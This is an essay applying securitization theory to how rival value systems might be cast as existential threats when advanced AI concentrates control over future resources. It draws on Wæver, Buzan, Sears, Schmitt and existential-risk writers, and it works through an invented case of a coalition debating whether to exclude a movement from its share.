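# Securitization theory and the framing of rival value systems as existential threats

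## What is securitization, and how could it apply to values?

In the study of international relations, securitization is the process by which a community comes to accept that an issue is an existential threat and justifies measures the community's ordinary rules would forbid. The theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan who worked at the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen in the late 1980s and the 1990s. They wrote about states, armies, migration and pollution, but not about artificial intelligence.

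Suppose advanced AI gave a handful of developers or governments control over most of the resources anyone will ever use. They would have to decide whose values those resources should serve. They might divide the resources among people who disagree, or they might declare a rival's values so dangerous that the rival must get nothing. The Copenhagen School developed securitization theory to study declarations of this form.

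### Security as a speech act

During the 1980s, security scholars disagreed about what the term "security" should cover. Some limited it to armies and war, while others wanted to add poverty, pollution or human rights. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver complained that this literature did not adequately explain what makes something a security problem. He rejected the assumptions he found in the debate that security exists as a fact before anyone speaks of it and that more security is always better.

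His own answer came from the philosophy of language. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, trace it to the lectures of J. L. Austin, who noticed that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. A couple who say "I do" at a wedding are getting married, and a dignitary who announces a ship's name gives it that name. Philosophers call such an utterance a speech act. As Stritzel (2007) explains in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, Austin held that speech acts have "felicity conditions", which must be met for them to work, whereas ordinary statements have truth conditions. A passer-by who shouts a name at the ship fails to name it, but hasn't said anything false.

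Wæver argued that the word "security" works in this way. By calling a protest movement a threat to national security, a minister moves it into a category where the state claims a special right to use "whatever means are necessary" to stop it. The category is for threats to survival. If a state ceases to exist as a sovereign unit, it can no longer address any other question, so such a threat has to come before everything else. Wæver took the pattern from war, in which each side uses all its forces because the outcome will decide who dictates terms to whom, and he thought that people could repeat it in non-military matters.

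Wæver also wrote that something is a security problem, by definition, when elites declare it to be one. He was describing how issues are classified, and the threats behind them can still be real. He gives the example of a foreign army crossing a border, and adds that a state then needs adequate troops as well as words. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates the difference in classification with road deaths, which far outnumber deaths from terrorism every year. Governments treat the roads as an ordinary problem, but since September 2001 they have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance, war and the suspension of civil rights. The comparison shows that emergency treatment does not simply follow the death toll, though it doesn't measure how dangerous terrorists are, or would have been without the surveillance.

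### From ordinary politics to emergency

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998) turned the idea into a method for telling securitization apart from politicization in military affairs, the economy, the environment, politics and the life of communities. Critical Legal Thinking summarizes the method's three-position scale. An issue is non-politicized when governments and the public take no interest in it. It is politicized when it becomes a matter of public policy, with debate and government spending under the usual rules. It is securitized when people treat it as an urgent matter of survival that stands above those rules. Issues can move in both directions. One of Wæver's examples is immigration to Europe, for which he cites research that found talk of security threats was crowding out an older debate about humanitarian duty and the domestic economy.

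The method also involves identifying several roles. The securitizing actor is whoever declares the threat. Baele and Thomson list political leaders, bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups as possible actors. The referent object is what the actor says is in danger and has a right to survive. It may be a state, an ideology, an industry, a nation, a religious community or the climate. Later writers added the term "referent subject" for whatever poses the threat. The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs.

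The actor and the referent object are usually different, so the actor speaks on the object's behalf. A state has officials with a recognized right to speak for it, but a society has none. In Wæver's words, a society "never speaks, it is only there to be spoken for". The lack of a recognized speaker is presumably a bigger problem when someone claims to speak for all humanity.

An actor who declares an existential threat has so far made only a securitizing move. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) treats as crucial the 1998 book's rule that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". If the audience refuses, the move has failed. Emergency measures need not have been taken yet, but the claim must resonate enough to give the actor a platform for measures that would otherwise have been out of reach. Those measures go "beyond rules that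 would otherwise bind", a phrase from the same book quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*. So a politician who calls a budget deficit an existential threat, and then asks parliament for an ordinary vote on an ordinary tax, has used the language of securitization without asking to go beyond the normal rules.

In the 1995 essay, uttering "security" is itself the act, whereas in the 1998 book the actor first offers an argument and the audience then comes to believe it. *WMD, WMD, WMD* points out that Austin distinguished between illocutionary acts, which one does in speaking, such as promising, and perlocutionary acts, which one brings about by speaking, such as convincing. Stritzel thinks the two versions are different enough to be separate theories. The 1998 version is more useful here because it lets an analyst tell a failed claim from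 a successful one, although it is vague about who the audience is and how to tell whether it has agreed.

The collapse of the communist regimes of Eastern Europe is the most instructive failure. On Wæver's account, these regimes could for decades treat almost any contact with the West as a threat to the system's survival, and so put it beyond discussion. They could do this even though they lacked popular legitimacy for most of that time. That changed in 1989, when they lost support within their own elites. When the final crisis came, nobody wanted to take the central position from which a call to order would have to come. The regimes could still invoke a threat to the system, but doing so no longer had any effect. Wæver called this a speech-act failure.

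### What helps a move succeed

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde named three "facilitating conditions", which Stritzel sets out and criticizes.

A securitizing move takes a standard form, presenting an issue as an urgent matter of survival that must take priority over others. A textbook introduction from E-International Relations describes a point of no return (if we do not deal with this, everything else will be irrelevant) and a possible way out. The way out matters because a speaker who predicts certain disaster and proposes nothing is unlikely to get emergency powers.

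The speaker's standing with the audience also matters. Generals and ministers start with an advantage when they talk about danger, because people already accept them as authorities on security. But a speaker with standing need not be visible. Stritzel describes how organized crime came to be seen as a major threat to the United States between the early 1950s and the late 1960s. The main securitizing actor, the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, long worked in the background, where it could influence the flow of information.

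The last condition concerns the features of the supposed threat. Tanks on a border, for example, make a securitizing move easier. In the American case, decades of gangster films also made it easier, because they had taught the public to fear machine guns, sharp suits and Italian accents. Stritzel reasonably objects that this condition brings objective facts back into a theory that was supposed to do without them. Wæver later restated the condition in terms of what people have historically associated with danger. This keeps the theory consistent, but it also means that a harmless group with a frightening reputation can satisfy the condition as well as a dangerous one.

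All three conditions affect whether an audience will believe a claim. Whether the audience would be right to believe it is a separate question, and answering it requires ordinary evidence about what the alleged threat can do and intends to do.

### Why the Copenhagen School preferred politics

Diskaya's *Towards a Critical Securitization Theory* reports that the 1998 book regarded security as a failure of normal politics. The first reason is the power of ruling elites. Wæver wrote that anyone who seeks fundamental change against a ruling elite's wishes is playing against an opponent who can change the rules at any time. Since the same people decide that there is an emergency and administer it, he saw no reliable way to stop them from using it for their own ends. Baele and Thomson add that emergency treatment narrows the room for dissent, an idea rooted in the work of the German jurist Carl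 Schmitt.

The other reason is that security thinking often leads people to use the wrong tools. Wæver collected several warnings about this for the environment, where activists had hoped that the word "security" would bring money and attention. Security thinking leads people to look for an enemy who acts deliberately, though pollution is mostly unintentional. It favours centralized state action where changes in prices and habits might do more. It divides the world into us and them, which draws attention away from one's own contribution to the problem. It also leads people to defend the current state of things whether or not it deserves defending.

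He recommended "less security, more politics". As he uses the words, people have security when they face a threat and have a response to it, and insecurity when they face a threat and have no response. In both conditions they are still thinking about threats, and it is better for them to no longer need to. This return to ordinary politics is called desecuritization. Western governments attempted something like it in the détente of the 1970s, when they tried to remove some of the threats that the Eastern regimes cited as excuses, so that those regimes might handle contact with the West as a challenge rather than a danger to their existence.

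The preference is a default, and it has critics. Critical Legal Thinking notes that some of them think climate change is dire enough to deserve emergency treatment, because nothing less would mobilize the necessary resources. If they are right about climate change, the same argument could apply to other issues.

### Advanced AI and shares of the future

The Copenhagen School wrote about threats to things that already exist. The AI case is about how to divide something that mostly does not exist yet, so analyzing it requires a few more concepts.

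A value system is a set of ultimate aims and moral commitments held by a person, a group or possibly an AI. Its share of the future is the resources, territory or influence it would control after the arrival of advanced AI. Today no value system controls very much for very long. Rulers need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate, and rulers die. Advanced AI might weaken both limits. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, a refusal would do the ruler little harm. If machines also did most research, including research on better machines, a small lead might grow into a large one. And since software does not age, a regime could use it to enforce the same values indefinitely. The result would be lock-in, in which one set of values holds power and nothing can displace it.

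Lock-in is possible, but nobody has shown that it will happen, and each step in this argument is open to doubt. Competitors may catch up, as they usually have with earlier technologies. Systems meant to preserve a set of values forever may preserve them badly. Courts, voters and rival states may intervene while they still can.

If a few actors came to hold such power, they would not have to keep everything for one creed. They could engage in moral trade, a bargain between holders of different values that leaves each better off by its own standards. Suppose that two groups must divide some territory in space. One wants as many flourishing lives as possible, and the other wants unspoiled wilderness. Because they care about different things, they can split the territory so that each receives 80 per cent of what it values. In a winner-takes-all fight, a group with an even chance of winning can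 expect 50 per cent, so it should prefer the bargain. Leaving aside the losses from fighting, which favour the bargain further, a group should prefer to fight only if it rates its chances above 80 per cent. Moral trade is therefore most fragile where one side is far ahead, a situation that advanced AI might create.

A threat claim can make a group prefer fighting to a bargain it ought to accept. Suppose victory is worth 100 to a group, which has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the bargain is worth 80. Someone then persuades its members that the rival, if it keeps any territory at all, has a 30 per cent chance of destroying everything. The bargain is now worth only 70 per cent of 80, or 56, so the fight looks better at 60. Only the group's belief about the danger has changed, not either side's values or strength, so it matters a great deal whether the 30 per cent is an honest estimate.

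Exclusion from a share would mean that no resources, territory or influence are available to pursue a value system's aims. This differs from harm to the people who hold those values, since a monk might live in comfort for centuries in a civilization that permits no monasteries. It also differs from getting a small share. A creed's followers may get very little from a fair negotiation if they are few and have little to offer, but they have still taken part in it.

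Applying securitization to values extends the theory and in one respect contradicts its original wording. Wæver insisted in 1995 that security refers to the state, and he distrusted phrases such as "global security". The 1998 book allows many more referent objects, but a private company that declares a moral outlook to be a danger to the long-term future is still unlike its usual cases. A harder problem is that extraordinary measures break rules that would otherwise bind, and no settled body of law governs who should receive distant stars. An analyst would have to find the broken rule elsewhere, in a constitution, a treaty, a company's charter or a public promise. If no rule existed, an exclusion might be unjust without being extraordinary in the theory's sense.

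### An invented case

Such a rule exists in the following fictional story. The Concord, a coalition of four governments and two companies, controls the world's most capable AI systems. Its charter promises a share of the resources beyond Earth to every value system with more than ten million adherents. Most of the Concord's members want to settle other solar systems. The Fallow movement, which has thirty million adherents, believes that people should leave nearly all the stars untouched forever.

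At first the issue is non-politicized, because only a few university departments care who owns a distant star. The charter politicizes it. At a conference on the shares, the Fallow delegates ask for a fifth of the total, the settlers offer a fiftieth, and both sides brief the newspapers against each other. This is still ordinary politics, even if it gets unpleasant.

Then the chair of the Concord tells the delegates that the Fallow movement will use whatever territory it receives to sabotage everyone else's settlements. The chair adds that once the movement has a foothold, nothing else the conference decides will matter, so the delegates must strike it from the charter that night. This speech is a securitizing move. The chair is the securitizing actor, humanity's long-term future is the referent object, and the Fallow movement is the referent subject. The extraordinary measure is breaking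 the charter's promise. The audience is first of all the delegates, because their votes can change the charter, but the engineers who run the AI systems may matter as much.

The facilitating conditions for securitization are good. The speech has the right form, with a point of no return and a way out. The chair directs the office that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the delegates are used to trusting its warnings. The threat is also easier to believe because a small Fallow cell once blew up a launch pad, and everyone remembers the pictures.

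If the delegates accept both the danger and the remedy, the securitization has succeeded, and the movement loses its share. If they believe the chair about the danger but vote for inspections, which the charter already allows, the move has failed, because they have not agreed to break any rule. The movement might also lose its share without any speech, if officials wrote an eligibility test that it could not pass. The Copenhagen model is hard to apply to that kind of exclusion, since nobody would have declared an emergency.

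It could emerge that the Fallow leaders had drawn up detailed plans for sabotage, or that the chair's own faction stood to inherit the share that the movement loses. The speech would still be a securitizing move, and the vote would still decide whether it succeeded. But both facts would matter a great deal in judging whether the delegates had voted well. Anyone judging that would have to read the plans, find out how many of the thirty million had ever heard of them, and ask whether inspectors could have stopped the rest.

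## How can someone else's values count as an existential threat?

In the invented case of the Concord, the chair accused the Fallow movement of planning sabotage. But a speaker can also declare a value system an existential threat when its followers plan no violence. The speaker can argue that a community will stop being itself if the rival way of life spreads, or that most of what could have made the future good would never exist if the rival's values became permanently dominant. The Copenhagen School studied the first kind of argument, which is about identity, mainly in Europe after the Cold War. The second kind comes from philosophers who write about extinction and advanced technology, and it applies more directly to the division of resources beyond Earth.

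### The survival of a "we"

Societal security is the survival of a community's identity. As Theiler explains in *Societal security and social psychology* (2003), a state survives by keeping its territory and sovereignty. A society is the group with which people primarily identify, which today is usually a nation or an ethnic group and in other periods has been a clan, a tribe or a religion. It survives as long as its language, its customs and its members' sense of belonging do, and the members value that survival for its own sake. State and societal security can conflict when a government pushes a minority to assimilate, which may make the state safer but endanger the minority's society.

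Wæver, Buzan and their colleagues developed the idea in a 1993 book on identity and migration. They wrote of "the ability of a society to persist in its essential character", a phrase that McSweeney (1996) criticizes in *Identity and security*. The threat need not be military. For example, the school read Denmark's initial rejection of the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, as a response to fears that integration would dissolve national identity. Theiler points out that rival explanations of such events emphasize economic motives and the calculations of elites.

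In *In Defence of Religion* (2000), Laustsen and Wæver applied securitization theory to faith. A religious community can be a referent object, much as a nation can, but they argued that believers may be defending the faith itself, and with it their relation to the sacred. Because religion concerns the ground of their whole existence, believers find it hard to be pragmatic when it is challenged. Suppose a state offers a congregation safety, schools and legal protection if it drops one article of its creed. Every member would survive, and so would the congregation's festivals and language, but a member who thinks salvation depends on that article will still regard the offer as an existential threat.

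Sheikh (2014), in *The Religious Challenge to Securitisation Theory*, objects that this account relies on a Western view that religion stays out of politics and that faith means separating the sacred from the worldly. *What happens when securitization theory meets islamism?*, the Danish Institute for International Studies' summary of the article, adds that Islamist cases challenge the assumption that securitization is always defensive. A movement may sincerely say that its faith is in danger and also intend to impose that faith on others. The University of Birmingham's *Why did religion become a security issue?*, which summarizes a 2026 review by Jocelyne Cesari, reports links between national identity and security in Christian, Hindu, Buddhist and Jewish settings too. The review describes religious groups both as targets of securitization and as participants in it.

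### Is there a fixed identity to defend?

McSweeney thinks the concept of societal security rests on a mistake about identity. He reads the 1993 book as treating a society's identity as a fact that scholars can discover, whereas he sees it as the provisional result of negotiation among people with different interests. History limits the possible results, so a shared identity is more plausible for Danes and Swedes than for Danes and Zulus, but people still choose among them and disagree. He also suspects that the book often reverses cause and effect, since people in Northern Ireland or the former Yugoslavia may have separate identities partly because of the conflict.

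McSweeney's more serious complaint concerns how to judge claims about identity. If a general says that tanks are massing on the border, others can go and look, but they have no comparable way to check a politician's claim that foreigners are destroying who "we" are. McSweeney imagines the French nationalist Jean-Marie Le Pen winning majority support for a racist idea of France, and asks on what grounds the theory could reject it. The 1993 book argued that only hindsight reveals who speaks legitimately for a society, because we learn later whom the society backed. But that answer relies on the notion of "society" that is in dispute. McSweeney concludes that settling such disputes takes moral judgment as well as facts, and that analysts should ask whose interests a claim about identity serves.

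Buzan and Wæver replied in 1997 that they, too, regard identities as socially constructed, but that an identity, once constructed, can change so slowly that an analyst may treat it as fixed for the few years of a crisis. Theiler finds this persuasive, and it does answer the charge that the school ignored change. It does not help in judging whether a claim made in a community's name deserves acceptance. It also works poorly for arguments about the far future, such as a group's demand for a share of the future so that its present character can last forever. Theiler concedes that the assumption of stability probably fails over such long periods.

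Theiler objects instead that the school writes as if societies had wishes and acted on them. Only individuals do, so the theory needs to explain why individuals care about their group's survival. He looks for an explanation in the minimal group experiments of the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues. Volunteers who had never met estimated the number of dots on a slide. The experimenter then privately told each one which of two groups they were in, supposedly according to whether they had guessed too high or too low, but in fact at random. Each volunteer then divided points worth money among members of the two groups, but could not keep any. They favoured their own group, and would even accept a smaller total for it if this increased its lead over the other. The results were similar when the experimenters openly assigned people by tossing a coin.

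These volunteers had no common language, faith or history to protect. The experiments suggest that two groups with only slightly different values might turn down a division that benefits both, because it benefits the rival more. Only a few points were at stake, though, and they do not show that people see every other group as an existential threat.

### A catastrophe that everyone survives

Writers on the long-term future commonly define an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definitions, which *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) quotes and criticizes. Bostrom's 2002 definition included any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition covers the premature extinction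 of such life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risk more briefly as a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which also covers extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and permanent dystopia.

All three definitions therefore allow for an existential catastrophe that kills nobody. One of the four types in Bostrom's 2013 article is a civilization that reaches technological maturity in an irredeemably flawed way. Technological maturity here means roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. An example could be a world government that gave everyone food, medicine and a long life but permanently prevented them from pursuing nearly everything of value.

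Whether a future is desirable depends on the standard used to judge it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss "super-beneficiaries", possible digital minds that would get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They write that, under many views that value creating good new lives, failing to create such minds would be an existential catastrophe. They also report the philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument against creating posthumans with such advantages, which is that these beings might have a dominant claim to scarce resources, to humanity's detriment. Each side could therefore see the other's preferred future as a disaster, even if everyone living in it were happy.

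The same reasoning applies to any value system that includes long-term goals. A believer who thinks worship is the purpose of creation could regard a permanently secular universe as the loss of nearly everything that mattered. Under these definitions, the loss must be permanent. Losing an election to people with terrible values is not an existential catastrophe if their opponents can win the next one, but locking in those values might be.

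Cremer and Kemp object that the definitions assume a particular moral outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines the hope that people will become something better than human, the aim of maximizing total well-being, and the view that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. They point out that Bostrom's typology counts a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of sustainable and equal human life without major technological progress would fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would accept this. To show that the outlook is unusual, they cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. That figure is weak evidence about the general public, whose views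 on the far future they admit are largely unknown.

Ord's formula looks more neutral because it leaves "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we cannot recognize a threat to our potential before deciding what that potential is. For instance, we would already need to know which societies are dystopias. They concede that most people can agree to avoid certain outcomes, such as a nuclear winter, without agreeing on what humanity's potential is. They propose studying extinction risk separately from the ethical question of which forms of society are good, and perhaps beginning the ethical work by identifying dystopias that most moral theories reject.

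I take the separation to be a good one for public argument, though it cannot remove values from the subject.

A definition of existential risk limited to extinction would leave out a permanent slave state, which nearly everyone would want to prevent. But audiences easily confuse the two kinds of disaster. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists repeatedly mistake Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe for an estimate of extinction. A speaker who calls a rival's values an existential risk may mean only that they would waste the future, while listeners think their lives are in danger.

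### From AIs to other people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned of disaster from AI, thinks that even a small difference in values could make a rival's permanent rule a catastrophe. For example, an otherwise humane AI that placed no value on avoiding boredom might fill the universe with one excellent experience, repeated endlessly. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks why this fear should apply only to AI.

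He reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. Two sets of values can agree in ordinary life because familiar options rank similarly under both. A very powerful agent searches a far larger range of options for the one that ranks highest by its own values. Across that range the two sets may no longer agree, and the agent's favourite future may be no better by the other set than a random arrangement of matter. Writers on AI risk call such an agent a "paperclipper", after an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips.

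These steps apply to humans as well as AIs. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life inside a machine that simulates perfect experiences, and Yudkowsky considers both futures worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, may read the same blogs and give to the same charities as negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would pursue bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer an empty universe. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which pleasure is best. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people could trust only their present selves, since their own values might shift after they read a book or fall in love.

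One reply is that humans would converge on similar values if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended adequately. Another reply, which he credits to Katja Grace, is that the examples of fragile value involve unusually destructive errors. A face without a nose looks wrong, but image generators trained on photographs rarely leave out the nose.

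Carlsmith does not endorse the extreme conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would create a future much better than one full of paperclips, and he distrusts judging people's values by how well they would do as dictator of the universe. People with different values already live together, partly because checks and balances mean they never have to find out what each would do with total power. He therefore suggests treating the problem as one of the balance of power as well as of values, and adds that people with good values need enough power to protect those values.

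A reader commenting on the essay makes the related argument that if every powerful stranger with different values made one's own position worse, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. But few people would expect to be better off if Earth had 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion, even though each would have a larger share of power. Strangers also trade, invent things and cooperate. The commenter acknowledges that the comparison fails if the newcomers are warlike or unite against everyone else.

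### What a share is worth

A numerical example helps show the difference between a rival's rule and a rival's presence. Suppose two rival value systems, A and B, each score the future from 0 to 100 in proportion to the resources devoted to their own aims, and are indifferent to what happens elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. They suggest that, by ordinary human standards, this might be at least 90 per cent as good as the best outcome, because total wealth would be so enormous. The table therefore includes a version of A that is easily satisfied.

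| Division of resources | A's score if proportional | A's score if easily satisfied | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B controls everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Even split | 50 | over 90 | 50 |
| 0.01% to A, 99.99% to B | 0.01 | about 90 | 99.99 |
| A controls everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Exclusion is a total loss for both versions of A. An even split leaves the proportional version with half of what it could have had and the easily satisfied version with nearly all. Exclusion can therefore be catastrophic for a value system even when coexistence with the same rival is not.

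Whether an even split is a catastrophe depends on what it is compared with. Cremer and Kemp also quote a more technical definition of existential catastrophe, the loss of a large fraction of expected value (value weighted by probability). If A and B would otherwise fight for everything with equal chances of winning, A's expected score is 50 with or without the split, so it loses nothing. If A had been certain of total control, it loses half. A's supporters might then describe the rival's mere presence as a disaster, even though all they would lose is their monopoly.

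Giving B 99.99 per cent of the future and A the rest is a good deal for both sides only if A is easily satisfied. Such an A should fight for everything only if its chance of winning exceeds about 90 per cent. B gives up only 0.01 percentage points, so it should accept this division to avoid even a one in 5,000 risk of losing everything. If A instead values resources in proportion to their amount, it has almost nothing to lose and should gamble its share on any chance of total victory better than one in 10,000. Anyone dividing the future therefore needs to know how quickly extra resources stop adding much value under each value system.

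Super-beneficiaries may also be far off. Many respondents to the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) doubted that super-beneficiaries could emerge within ten years of the first digital mind. The arithmetic applies equally to human groups whose values differ in the same way.

### Taking a share, attacking and creating horrors

So far B has only used resources that A wanted. That gives a proportional A a motive to exclude B, since exclusion would double A's score from 50 to 100. A has this motive whether or not B is dangerous, which is a reason to examine A's claims of danger carefully.

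A division of resources that suits two parties may not protect them if one would use its share to attack the other. Shulman and Bostrom think it is harder to stop one party from later overriding the other's interests than to describe a division that suits both. A party holding 0.01 per cent of resources is vulnerable to attack. It may also lose its position without violence, because digital minds could copy themselves quickly and outvote everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom suggest rules that people might accept for humans with the same abilities, such as quotas on reproduction or a requirement that those who copy themselves share their vote with the copies. Such rules limit how a party's share can grow without taking the share away. Judging whether a particular group is likely to attack requires evidence about that group.

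B might also keep the peace and fill its territory with things A finds terrible, such as vast numbers of suffering minds. Suppose each percentage point of resources in B's hands now subtracts two points from A's score. An even split gives A 50 points for its own half and takes away 100 for B's, a total of minus 50. A would prefer an empty universe, so coexistence is a catastrophe for A. Even then, banning the terrible use might solve the problem and leave B its share. Shulman and Bostrom propose limiting the efficient production of misery as part of a compromise, arguing that humanity can thrive without it and that avoiding it is extremely important on many moral views.

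A ban of this kind needs broad agreement about what is terrible, and some people's values lead them to object to much more than suffering. Members of the Fallow movement can live with the settlers and enjoy their own untouched region if they merely place no value on settled stars. But if they see every settlement as a desecration, they could find an equal split intolerable, although the settlers have never threatened them. Their delegates might ask for the same fifth of the stars in either case, so the Concord would have to find out which view they held.

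## Does speaking for all humanity make exclusion more likely?

The chair of the Concord claimed to be defending humanity's long-term future, and it is hard to name a larger referent object. Such a claim ought to make exclusion harder, because the people a speaker might want to exclude are human too. But it could also make exclusion easier, because an audience that believes a movement endangers everyone who will ever live may feel that no treatment of it is too harsh.

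### Security on a scale above the state

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, studied macrosecuritization, or securitization with a referent object larger than a state, such as a civilization or humanity. Their earlier work had led them to expect securitization mostly among states and similar groups, because such groups easily come to see each other as threats, whereas someone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience.

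The Cold War is the usual example of macrosecuritization. Western leaders claimed to defend the free world, Soviet leaders claimed to defend socialism, and each side thought its way of life was right for people everywhere. Both treated local conflicts as parts of the larger one, so a civil war in a small country could become a contest over the fate of the world. The larger conflict also restrained some smaller ones. Greece and Turkey, for instance, had to remain allies against the Soviet Union despite their hostility toward each other.

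Buzan and Wæver distinguish inclusive universalisms, such as liberalism and communism, which offer one way of life to all people, from exclusive ones, such as Nazi racial doctrine, which claim superior rights for a single group. Followers of an inclusive creed can still be intolerant. Liberal democracies tend to recognize each other as similar, but a communist state tends to see itself as the only true representative of communism and other communist states as impostors. A coalition that offered its values to the whole world might therefore be harshest towards groups with a slightly different version of them.

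### Why great powers fail to act for humanity

In *Existential Security* (2020), the Canadian scholar Nathan Sears proposed that governments make humankind their referent object. He was concerned with dangers that people create and that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. He argued that national security policies deal badly with such dangers and could make them worse. For example, a state may build weapons to protect itself and so add to the risk of a war that nobody survives. Sears wanted states and global institutions to rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead, and to plan across generations.

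Sears's list of dangers is narrower than Bostrom's because it leaves out catastrophes that kill nobody. By his standard, the settlers could call the Fallow movement an existential threat only if they showed that it might bring down civilization, not merely because it would leave the stars empty.

In his 2023 dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, Sears asked why states keep failing to take extraordinary action for humanity's survival. He compared three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the making of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014. He found that the story that a technology endangers humanity, so rival powers should jointly restrain themselves, competes with another story. In that one, a rival power endangers the nation, so the nation must get the technology first.

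Since no world government can act for humanity, the outcome depends on which account of the threat the great powers believe. Sears thought their choice was shaped by how stable the distribution of power was, by which domestic groups could influence the state and what they wanted, and by what leaders believed about threats. He concluded that macrosecuritization fails when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the shared danger.

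The atomic case fits this well. In 1946 the United States, which already had the bomb, proposed the Baruch Plan for international control. The Soviet government would not agree to forgo the bomb until the Americans had given up theirs. According to a summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears's work, President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

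The biological case fits less well. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the United States ended its biological weapons programme to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons. States first dismantled their programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated the treaty. So fear of a rival can sometimes lead to the restraint that Sears wanted.

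Other explanations of failure do not depend on rivalry. Uchaev and Kvartalnov's *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* uses the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987–1992 to argue that policymakers "eternalize" global threats. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* emphasizes timing. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it was an existential threat, and by the time most of them recognized the danger, it had become hard to give up. Sears could not rule out these explanations with only three main cases, one of them unfinished.

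Sears's definition of failure causes another difficulty. He counts a macrosecuritization as failed if states do not respond well enough to reduce or neutralize the danger, whereas the Copenhagen School asks only whether the audience accepts the claim. Governments could sincerely accept that a technology threatens humanity and then choose emergency measures that do not work. Sears would call that a failure, but it would not show that they had put their own nations first.

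### The enemy of humanity

The danger was a technology in all three of Sears's main cases, but the German jurist Carl Schmitt was concerned with what happens when people are the danger. He sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Carl Schmitt*, 2010). His argument about humanity comes from *The Concept of the Political*, first published in 1927.

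Schmitt held that politics depends on a distinction between friend and enemy. For him, enemies are groups that might come to kill each other, and they need not be evil. Humanity includes everyone, so it can have no enemy, "at least not on this planet", as Kumankov (2015) quotes him. A state that goes to war in humanity's name is still one state fighting another, but it has claimed for itself a word that also covers its opponent. In *The Concept of the Political*, Schmitt warned that this denies the enemy "the quality of being human" and makes him an outlaw, and that the war can then become extremely inhumane. Peace also becomes harder to make than in a dispute over territory, because a bargain with an enemy of humanity looks like complicity.

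Schmitt's own party, the Nazis, murdered millions of people in the name of a single race, which is a strong objection to blaming the word "humanity" for exclusion. Appeals to humanity have also protected people accused of terrible things. Prosecutors at Nuremberg charged the Nazi broadcaster Hans Fritzsche with crimes against humanity, among other offences, and the judges heard his defence and acquitted him.

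Schmitt's alternative is also unattractive. He thought that only a group's own members could decide whether another group's differences threatened their way of life, and that no third party could mediate. If people divided the future on that principle, the settlers and the Fallow movement would each be the sole judge of whether the other endangered them. His warning about outlaws is still useful to someone who rejects this principle.

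Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, apply what they call the "Schmittian lesson" to Sears's proposal, which they regard as a securitizing move in its own right. They ask whether it would protect humanity or promote "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Whoever defines humanity also gains a say over how to protect it, and the definition has changed before. Europeans once classed some peoples as savages who belonged to nature rather than to humanity.

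Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks as threats. A threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk concerns conditions that might make harm possible later. Emergency powers against threats have a limited target, but powers against risks can extend to almost anything. Their example is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which they think leads towards surveillance of the whole planet. The same could happen with value systems. A movement preparing an attack is a threat, but if emergency powers also covered the risk that a movement's followers might someday turn violent, they could be used against almost every large movement.

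Hobson and Corry cite a long record of violence in the name of humanity and civilization, but they do not examine a case in which a policy like Sears's had this effect. Still, the subject of their suspicion seems neglected. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics or the power of large technology companies.

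### Is the danger China or the machine?

The two stories that Sears described reappeared in a dispute over *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm. He expected AI to far surpass human ability within years, and thought it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He concluded that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win", and expected the American government to run its development as a national project.

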